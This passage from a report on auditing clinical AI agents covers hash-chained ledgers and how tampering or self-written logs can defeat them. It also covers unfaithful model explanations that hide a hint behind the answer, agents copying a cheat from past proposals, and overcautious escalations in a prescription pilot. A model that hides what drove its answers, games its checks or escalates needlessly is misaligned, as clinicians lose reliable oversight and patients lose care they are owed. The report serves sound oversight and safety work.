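3. **Write the decision record.** This is the part people read. It lists the evidence, the rules applied and their versions, the rejected options, the verdict, the sign-offs needed and the outcome.
4. **Add a ledger entry.** A compact entry holds the hashes, the verdict, the time, the exact build of the reviewer software and the hash of the previous entry.
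5. **Sign the entry.** A digital signature shows which component wrote it.

In the team's example of a patient moving to a nursing facility, the discharge order arrives at 14:02:11, the software freezes the data 34 seconds later, and the ledger entry follows at 14:03:10. The decision record gives the reasons the planner passed over two facilities. One was closest to the family, but nobody had confirmed that it could provide the right care. The other could give intravenous antibiotics but was outside the insurer's network.

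The sample record holds a hash of the patient's data and links to the chart, including a query for the latest creatinine result (a measure of kidney function). Someone who runs that query a month later may get a newer result. The hash would show that the data had changed but couldn't recover the old value, so the hospital also has to keep a frozen copy of the data.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

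Because each entry includes the hash of the one before, the entries form a chain. The idea is old: *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, computes each hash like this:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. Its results are too long to work out by hand, so the example below uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 113 times the dose in milligrams, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 200.

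Suppose the planner proposes 4 mg of warfarin and the doctor lowers it to 3 mg, but a software fault makes the executor order 4 mg anyway.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner proposes 4 mg | 7 × 200 + 113 × 4 = 1,852 | 852 |
| 2 | Doctor signs 3 mg | 7 × 852 + 113 × 3 = 6,303 | 303 |
| 3 | Executor orders 4 mg | 7 × 303 + 113 × 4 = 2,573 | 573 |

Later, someone changes entry 2 to "Doctor signs 4 mg" to hide the fault. An auditor who recalculates its hash gets 416, but the stored hash is 303. If the culprit also replaces 303 with 416, entry 3's stored hash no longer matches, because it should now be 364. To hide the change, the culprit would have to rewrite every entry that follows.

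The toy function is easy to cheat because many doses share the same last three digits. With SHA-256, finding a different entry with the same hash is not feasible in practice.

ClinGuard verified a chain of 100,000 entries in about two-thirds of a second, and adding an entry to a chain of that length took no longer than adding one to a chain of 100.

### What the chain can't prevent

Someone with full control of the ledger can tamper with it and still leave a valid chain. They can delete entries from the end. In the example, removing entry 3 leaves entries 1 and 2 correctly linked. They can also replace the whole chain and recalculate every hash. Signatures make this harder, unless that person holds the signing key.

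*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an organisation's log of its own activity still requires outsiders to trust that organisation. The remedy is a witness outside the organisation's control, such as a time-stamping service. ClinGuard requires the hospital to send the latest hash to such a witness at regular intervals. If the witness holds 573, an auditor will notice that neither the shortened chain, which ends in 303, nor the rewritten one, which ends in 364, matches it. Only the hash leaves the hospital, so the witness receives no patient data.

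Entries made since the last published hash remain unprotected. If the hospital publishes a hash once a day, someone could delete that afternoon's entries before the next one goes out. ClinGuard therefore also requires storage that can't be overwritten and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. It doesn't use a blockchain, which it describes as useful only between parties with no shared authority, such as a hospital and an insurer.

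### Events that never entered the record

A chain protects only what someone wrote down. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents, and in every one, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. The researchers gave records of test runs to language models and a human panel. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations to the records.

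*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites another result from that work, in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain failed because a false entry gets a valid hash just as a true one does.

A hospital's ordering system logs every order it receives, so it can serve as a second record, kept separately from the agent's audit record. Staff can check that each of the agent's orders in one log also appears in the other. If the ordering system shows four orders from the agent's account and the audit record shows three, the agent may have placed an order through a route that isn't logged, or the audit record may have lost an entry. The agent needs its own account, one that staff can't use, because otherwise a person may have placed the extra order.

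Sign-offs also need a record that the agent doesn't write itself. When an agent logs that the doctor confirmed a dose, the entry shows only that the agent's interface registered a click. Zhao recommends that a separate authorisation system record each approval, along with the exact details it covers. For the warfarin order, those would be the patient, the drug and the 3 mg dose. The ordering system could then have refused the request for 4 mg.

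Outsiders can also use independent records to check a hospital's general claims, such as "a doctor approved every change of warfarin dose in March". Zhao proposes that before anyone opens the logs, the hospital settle the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. One unapproved dose change then disproves the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim is harder, because every change needs a matching approval. If the approvals for one afternoon are lost, the right verdict on that afternoon's orders is "undecidable", since a missing record doesn't prove a missing approval. The method has not been tested yet, and the worked case uses invented records.

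### Tracing each claim to a source

*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (Guan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents Healink, a system designed to answer patients' questions after treatment. Healink keeps an unusually detailed log of every handover between its four agents, every constraint it applies, every source it retrieves and every safety flag.

Suppose a patient asks whether her new tablets are making her dizzy. The log would show that the first agent classed the question as routine, a second matched the tablets to her prescription, and a third searched separately for side effects and low blood pressure. Each claim in the reply comes with the type of source, an identifier, a quotation or extract, and a grade for the strength of the evidence.

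In a blinded comparison of 85 cases, 16 doctors rated the system's replies above those of practising physicians. This tested the answers, but Guan and colleagues report no test of whether an investigator could use the log to find the cause of a wrong one. They call the log a "complete forensic record", which is too strong because the system writes the log about itself.

The FHIR standard for health records has formats for some of this information. A Provenance entry records who or what created or changed an item in the chart, and an AuditEvent entry records an event such as someone opening a file. A hospital could use these entries to link an order to the full audit record. It should first check what its software supports, because FHIR versions and the fields in use differ between sites, as *ClinGuard* points out.

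### When the stated reasons are false

A source attached to a claim doesn't prove that the model based the claim on that source. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out what drove the answer, so a record that stores it may still not explain the decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model added 36 and 59 partly from memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

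A model's explanation of a medical answer can leave out what influenced that answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to three commercial models from 2025 and added a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned it in about half of the cases. In a hospital, a referral letter that says "probably migraine" could similarly lead a planner to that diagnosis, while the planner's stated reasons list only the patient's symptoms.

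Other researchers have removed a stated reason from the question and checked whether the answer changed. Afolabi and colleagues found that the answer changed for only about 10% of reasoning steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six mostly small or older models on 150 questions, and the answer changed for 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models had cited. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). They attribute this difference to models taking shortcuts and justifying the answer afterwards.

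These removal tests are weaker evidence than the hints. If five findings all point to pneumonia, removing any one of them doesn't change a sound diagnosis, even if the doctor or model used all five. Easy questions tend to contain more such clues, which could also explain the lower figure for correct answers.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which a model's stated reasons tended to be faithful when it needed to write out its reasoning to do the task. Barez and colleagues still advise against treating stated reasons as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer, though they recommend using them for communication and monitoring. Yet in a sample of papers from 2024 and 2025, 14 of the 35 on medical AI relied on chains of thought as explanations. That count is approximate because a language model classified the papers.

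The audit record should therefore keep the planner's stated reasons but label them as the model's own account, which an investigator can test. Suppose the stated reason for lowering a warfarin dose was an antibiotic. The investigator can restore the frozen data and run the planner 20 times with the antibiotic on the medication list and 20 times without it. Repeated runs are necessary because the model's output may vary. If the planner proposes the same reduction just as often without the antibiotic, the stated reason probably wasn't decisive.

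A hospital can rerun a past decision only if it can still run the same model with the same instructions. The vendor may have withdrawn that model, so the contract should specify how long old versions will stay available. Fixed rules are easier to rerun because the hospital can keep a copy of the code.

### Privacy, storage and access

A record detailed enough for an investigator contains much of the patient's chart. One safeguard is to keep the patient's data out of the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers hashes and decisions, and the data is encrypted and stored alongside it. When the retention period ends, the software erases the data but keeps the entry, and logs the erasure. The chain can still be verified afterwards, so an auditor can confirm that a decision took place and how it ended, but can no longer reconstruct why it was made. The retention period therefore has to outlast any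 likely investigation and meet any legal minimum.

Hashes can leak information too. There are only a couple of hundred plausible INR results, so anyone with the hash of a bare result could try each value until one matched. Adding a long random number to the result before hashing prevents this, as long as the software erases that number along with the data. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that an entry's size can also leak information, since a large entry may indicate a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes making all entries the same length.

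The chain itself takes up little space. ClinGuard's 100,000 test entries filled 48.4 megabytes, so a hospital whose agents made 1,000 entries a day would need less than 200 megabytes a year. The frozen data and decision records take up more space, particularly if they include scans.

Different readers need different parts of the record. Someone investigating a patient's injury needs the full record of that case. The developer can often start with less. ClinGuard's incident reports, for example, contain hashes, rule versions, reason codes and a short summary with as little patient information as possible. Patients have a strong claim to know what the system did in their care, and will usually need a plain-language account as well as the log. The record is as sensitive as the chart, so the hospital should also log who opens it.

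Planner agents shouldn't be able to read the record at all, since they might copy a cheat from a past proposal, as agents did in Vaid's experiments.

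## Testing the system before and during live use

A hospital needs to know how often the system goes wrong before it lets agents act without sign-off. An audit record explains only one decision, so the hospital needs records of many. It can gather them in five stages. In the first three, nothing the agents produce affects patient care.

The conditions below are suggestions. The hospital should set numerical targets for them before each stage begins, because people are tempted to lower a target after seeing the results.

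| Stage | What it can show | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Whether the agents reach the right answer when the outcome is known | Results meet the target on cases nobody used to adjust the system | – |
| Injected faults | Whether the checks stop known kinds of error and let sound proposals through | The checks stop every fault that could cause serious harm | A fix changes how the agents answer past cases |
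| Shadow mode | How the system copes with the hospital's own patients and data | Clinicians find no serious error in a large enough sample, and staff could handle the escalations | An error appears that the fault tests didn't cover |
| Sign-off on every action | What clinicians do with the proposals | Clinicians rarely need to correct a proposal, and their reviews are careful | A serious error occurs, or overrides rise |
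| Limited autonomy | How often actions go wrong when nobody reviews them first | Each further task passes through the earlier stages | A serious silent error occurs, or the model, rules or workflow change |

### What to measure

- **Silent errors** are the most dangerous and the hardest to count, because nobody flagged them. If 1,000 referrals went out without review, clinicians could read a random 100. Finding two wrong ones suggests about 20 in total, though the true number could be anywhere from a few to about 70.
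- **Missed escalations** are cases that the agents should have passed to a clinician but didn't. Some turn out well by luck, so this count can warn of trouble before any patient is harmed.
- **Needless escalations** are cases that the agents could have handled safely. They use up the time that clinicians need for the difficult ones.
- **The override rate** is the share of proposals that clinicians change or refuse.
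- **Time to review** covers both how long a case waits and how long the clinician spends on it.

Some of these measures can be interpreted only together. If the override rate falls from 12% to 3%, the proposals may have improved, or clinicians may have stopped reading them. A drop in reading time from 90 seconds to 15 would make the second explanation more likely.

### Past records and injected faults

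Testing on past records can cover hundreds of cases quickly. Ferber and colleagues tested MIRA this way in a simulation, so the agent's lead over four physicians doesn't show that real patients would do better with it. Halamka and Cerrato note in *An Expanding Role for Agentic AI in Healthcare* that most studies of such agents have not involved actual patients.

Records also contain only what clinicians chose to do at the time. If an agent orders a scan that the clinicians didn't, there is no result to show whether the scan would have helped.

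Fault tests cover situations that past records may not contain. ClinGuard's test altered the planner's proposals, but a hospital can also put faults into the data and the connections between agents. It might remove an allergy from a test patient's chart, switch off the drug database, or send the executor an order that the reviewer has blocked.

### READY: choosing what to escalate

Before live use, the hospital also needs a rule for which results the system may accept and which it must send to a clinician. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose this rule and tests it on clinical audits, which check past care against a standard.

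In one audit, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the patient's usual creatinine level, the time of the scan and the later results, then apply the standard definition. It answers "yes", "no", "too little data" or "medically ambiguous", and gives its confidence as a percentage. "Too little data" can be the correct answer, so it doesn't automatically trigger an escalation.

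The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent on all 750 cases and compare its answers with the reference answers.
2. Use half the cases to choose a confidence threshold. The system accepts answers at or above the threshold and sends the others to a clinician. The best threshold needs the least human review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points.
3. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the other half.
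4. Approve the arrangement only if the lower 95% confidence limit for its reliability reaches the target.

The extra five points in the second step allow for chance. Across a range of targets, 95% of thresholds chosen with this margin passed the final test, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

Reliability here means the share of cases that the agent and clinician together get right:

reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

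In this formula, *c* is the share of cases the system accepts, *a* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 70.4% of cases and was right on about 83.7% of those. If *h* is 90%, the combined reliability of the system and clinician is 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 85.6%.

The table shows four of the 16 systems tested with a target of 76%. The first column of figures comes from the first half of the cases, and the other columns come from the second half.

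| System | Accuracy alone | Sent to a clinician | Reliability | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Pass |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Pass |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Fail |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Pass, with no autonomy |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold met the target without full human review.

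The 90% accuracy for clinicians is an assumption, since no clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Sonnet 5 would still pass if clinicians were right only 68% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right 81% of the time. A hospital should measure its own clinicians' accuracy on the cases the agent escalates, because those may be harder than average.

A target of 76% might be enough for a first look at old records, but it is far too low for treatment. With Sonnet 5, the system would accept a wrong answer without review in about 11% of all audits. Raising the target to 85% would send more than 90% of cases to clinicians, whichever system the hospital used. For high-risk decisions, the agent's confidence therefore shouldn't be enough to skip the sign-off.

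### What a clean record proves

Reliability is an average, so it can hide rare errors that cause serious harm. If a system handles *n* independent cases without a serious error, the 3/*n* rule of thumb gives an approximate 95% upper limit on its rate of such errors. The same rule applies when a hospital sets autonomy levels. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

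The usual 95% limit is the failure rate *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The last column uses the same method with 4.74 in place of 3.

| Cases | Highest plausible rate after no serious errors | Errors this would allow in 10,000 cases | Highest plausible rate after one serious error |
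|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.016% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But the rule assumes that reviewers noticed every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper limit after 300 clean cases is 2% instead of 1%. Repeated decisions about a few patients also provide less evidence than the same number of decisions about different patients.

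For high-risk decisions, collecting enough cases soon becomes impractical. A clinic that changes 20 warfarin doses a day would need 150 working days, or about seven months, to collect 3,000 cases. Hospitals running the same version of a system could pool their results, but until they have enough cases, safety has to depend on sign-off and fixed limits on what the executor can do.

### Shadow mode in practice

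A project in four Ugandan districts shows why the agents' answers should stay hidden at this stage. According to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*, an iAfrica.com article, an AI interpreted fever cases for four months while community health workers made their own assessments without seeing its answers. Their agreement with the AI therefore couldn't have come from deferring to it. The project reported very high agreement but published no percentage or number of cases.

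The project also ran into problems that tests on past records would have missed, including supply shortages, faulty devices and unreliable connections. In its second phase, the workers see the AI's answer, so researchers can find out whether this improves the workers' decisions or replaces their judgement.

### Penda Health: better notes, no clear benefit to patients

Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool called AI Consult on a large scale in live care. The tool reads the notes of clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, and gives a green, yellow or red response. Green means no concern, and yellow offers optional advice. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can still proceed without changing anything.

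*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. For those without it, the tool ran in shadow mode, so the researchers knew which warnings would have appeared. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

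The warnings had little effect at first, with 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ending with a red warning unresolved. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The figure fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the other. The team also found during live use that responses slowed when many clinicians worked at once. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports two deaths that might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts.

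In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the trial randomised clinicians, which left some clinics with very uneven groups, including one with 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease.

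Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes more highly. Better notes may eventually improve health, but the trial was too small to detect a modest effect. One of its authors told WEMU that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. The researchers also warn that the trial can't rule out rare harms.

The trial shows why a hospital should check whether overrides were justified as well as count them. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice linked to red alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

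### AMIE with a physician watching

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients by text before urgent care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It also told them about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient asked or was seriously distressed, or if there was a risk of harm. The team had first run a pilot with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check the data.

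The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat. They spoke up in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers switched to a faster model halfway through, so each version was used in only about 50 chats, and the rate for either one could be as high as about 6%.

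AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as those of the treating clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. In 16 of 60 surveys, the treating clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians read what the system gives them, even during a study.

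*Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) lists the lack of a comparison group among the study's limits. A physician also had to attend every chat, so the arrangement tests safety but saves no time.

In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health (*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). The trial is meant to compare Google's conversational AI with standard practice among patients across the country. At the time, it had not started and still needed ethics board approval. The announcement does not give the number of patients or the main outcome.

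### Utah: from sign-off to limited autonomy

Utah is testing the last two stages with prescription renewals. A system from the company Doctronic checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and decides whether to renew. It can renew 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A clinician must already have prescribed the drug, and the system cannot renew painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, according to Tanner's *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (2026).

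At the start of the pilot, a physician reviewed each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that this check covers the first 250 patients, followed by retrospective review for the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead reports a threshold of 250 prescriptions per drug class, after which the AI handles renewals in that class on its own.

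Spread over 192 drugs, the pilot's 1,250 patients would average fewer than seven per drug, too few to reveal most problems with a particular drug. Even if none of the 1,250 patients had a serious error, the true overall rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.24%.

Doctronic's physicians reviewed the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and TechTarget reports that the physicians considered 31% of these escalations overcautious.

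Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a physician disagreed with and escalated about nine without good reason. If the physicians were right, those six or seven would have been undetected errors if the AI had acted alone. Before launch, the company reported that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the earlier result was a poor guide to how often physicians would object to renewals.

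The live results are also limited because the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Agreement at the time of renewal also can't reveal harm that develops later. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objects that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians (ACP) adds that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. Utah could test both objections by comparing the pilot patients' later hospital admissions and blood tests with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

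The programme is growing anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

A hospital that copies the staged approach should decide in advance when it would return to the previous stage. For example, it could restore review before dispatch if physicians disagree with more than 2% of renewals in any month, or with a single one that could have caused serious harm.

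### Few live tests of separate agents

Most evidence from live care concerns simpler designs than the planner, executor and reviewer described here.

| System | Setting | Design | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | Simulation based on past cases | One agent with tools | None during the test |
| AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess | Live, 100 patients | One agent | A physician watched every chat |
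| AI Consult | Live, including a randomised trial | One model commenting on a clinician's notes | The clinician made every decision |
| Doctronic | Live pilot | Described publicly as one system | Physicians reviewed renewals, at first before dispatch |

AI Consult resembles a reviewer agent, but it checks a human's work and can't block anything. Halamka and Cerrato describe a two-agent version of AMIE, but the Boston study didn't use it.

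Researchers have tested systems with separate roles on past cases (the UT Southwestern radiotherapy planner), on synthetic patients and hospital records (ClinGuard), and with actors playing patients (g-AMIE). If a vendor offers a three-agent product but cites live results from a single-agent one, the hospital should still start by testing the three-agent product on past records and with deliberately introduced faults. The single-agent results can't show whether information is lost between agents or whether the reviewer stops the planner's mistakes.

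## What the law assigns to clinicians, hospitals and developers

When an agent's mistake injures a patient, liability law decides who must pay compensation. Regulation sets duties that the developer and the hospital must meet before any injury occurs, such as keeping logs and letting a clinician overrule the software. Legislators and judges developed most of these rules before any agent could place an order, so lawyers have to fit the planner, executor and reviewer into categories meant for doctors, employers and products.

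### Who can be sued in the United States

State law governs most injury claims, so the details vary. Suppose the man on warfarin has a serious bleed because the doctor signed too high a dose, after the planner missed a second interacting drug. He could bring several claims:

| Defendant | Claim | What the patient must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Malpractice | The doctor fell below the standard of care, which caused the bleed | A competent doctor would also have relied on that screen |
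| Hospital | Vicarious liability | A hospital employee was negligent at work | The doctor wasn't negligent, or wasn't an employee |
| Hospital | Corporate negligence | The hospital chose, tested or monitored the system carelessly | It tested the system properly |
| Developer | Product liability | A defective design or poor warning caused the bleed | The doctor should have caught the error |

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent clinician in the same field would have done in the same situation. Expert witnesses usually tell the jury what that would have been. The standard applies to the doctor's conduct, so following an agent's recommendation is not a complete defence. The standard can also change with practice, so if most doctors come to use agents to check for drug interactions, a doctor who refuses may have to explain why.

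Employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but an AI agent isn't an employee. A claim about the agent would more naturally be for corporate negligence, which covers the hospital's own failures. An overloaded review queue could support such a claim if the hospital knew that its doctors had only 20 seconds to review each case.

Claims against developers face more obstacles. Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, but a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot's design go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Under the "learned intermediary" rule, the maker of a drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. That rule would be hard to apply to an executor that acts without a doctor.

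Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also limit claims against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the agency's strictest review. The FDA allows most AI devices onto the market through a less strict review, based on similarity to a device already sold, and this generally does not protect their makers from such claims.

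In practice, the care provider is usually held responsible in most states, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner. He also described a "standoff" between hospitals and AI companies over who will control the agents and be responsible for them.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians who use AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a jury, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a case in which treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice.

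When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. Participants seemed to credit doctors both for following normal practice and for following the AI.

In a later experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

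| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Participants sided against the radiologist more often when the AI disagreed. In both experiments they read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear experts and lawyers and then deliberate, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

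The results still matter for the design of the clinician's screen. Showing the doctor a reviewer agent's objection can prevent an error, but if the doctor overrules it and the patient is harmed, the audit record will contain a warning that jurors may take very seriously. A doctor who fears this may follow the agent against their own judgement. A short note written at the time, explaining why the doctor overruled the objection, would give them something to rely on in court.

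### The FDA's test for decision-support software

Software that counts as a medical device may need FDA review before anyone can sell it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and isn't binding. To escape regulation as a device, a software function must meet all four criteria:

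1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

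A single INR result counts as medical information, so a planner that reads it can meet the first two criteria. Software that analyses continuous readings from a glucose monitor is a device, because those readings count as a pattern. Software that analyses CT scans, such as the UT Southwestern radiotherapy system, is also a device.

The third criterion separates options from instructions. A ranked list of treatments for the doctor to consider meets it, while a specific "directive" does not. When only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends only that option, as long as it meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. It's unclear whether a planner that proposes exactly 4 mg of warfarin would qualify, because another doctor might reasonably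 choose 3.5 mg or skip a dose. Software that advises patients directly is a device, so the exclusion doesn't cover a system like AMIE.

#### What independent review requires

The fourth criterion matters most for the clinician's sign-off. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give, in plain language:

- the intended users, patients and purpose
- the data the software needs, and how good that data has to be
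- how the developer built and validated the method, including the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about this patient, including data that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The most important information should come first, so that the clinician isn't overloaded. The agency considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning and automation bias gets worse under pressure. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke from ordinary medical information can therefore avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

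### Why an agent that acts fits the test badly

The exclusion is meant for software that leaves the decision about a patient's care to a professional. The FDA's examples of unregulated software give that professional information or options, such as a set of orders to choose from, a reminder or a summary. An executor that orders a test without sign-off gives nobody a recommendation to review, so it seems unable to meet the third or fourth criterion. Purely administrative work, such as scheduling, has a separate exclusion.

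A planner whose proposals always need sign-off fits the exclusion better, especially if it offers several options. But the exclusion depends on what the developer *intended* the software to let a clinician do, so qualifying for it is weak evidence that anyone actually carries out an independent review. A product could qualify because its screen shows all the evidence, then be used in a hospital where doctors have no time to read it.

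The reviewer agent is harder to classify. The FDA lists drug-interaction warnings for professionals among its examples of unregulated software. But a reviewer that silently blocks an order or returns it to the planner makes the decision itself, and the doctor may never know that the order existed. Software that applies the same interaction rule could therefore be regulated or unregulated, depending on what it does with the result.

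The "basis" of a recommendation is also hard to identify when several agents contributed to it. The planner's written reasons may leave out what influenced it, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. A developer would have a stronger case if it showed the source data, the rules applied and any objections, all of which a doctor can check.

The FDA looks at each software function, so developers can't avoid regulation of a dosing function by combining it with unregulated summaries. They also need to plan updates to the regulated function. Becker's Hospital Review notes that FDA guidance from August 2025 lets developers of AI devices describe future changes in advance, along with how they will test and monitor them.

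The fourth criterion can also work against the clinician in court. A developer may avoid regulation because the clinician can check the software's advice, then argue after an injury that the clinician should have caught the mistake.

### State laws that require a human decision

#### California

California law deals more directly with agents that act on their own. AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), sets two main rules for hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing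 such a function.

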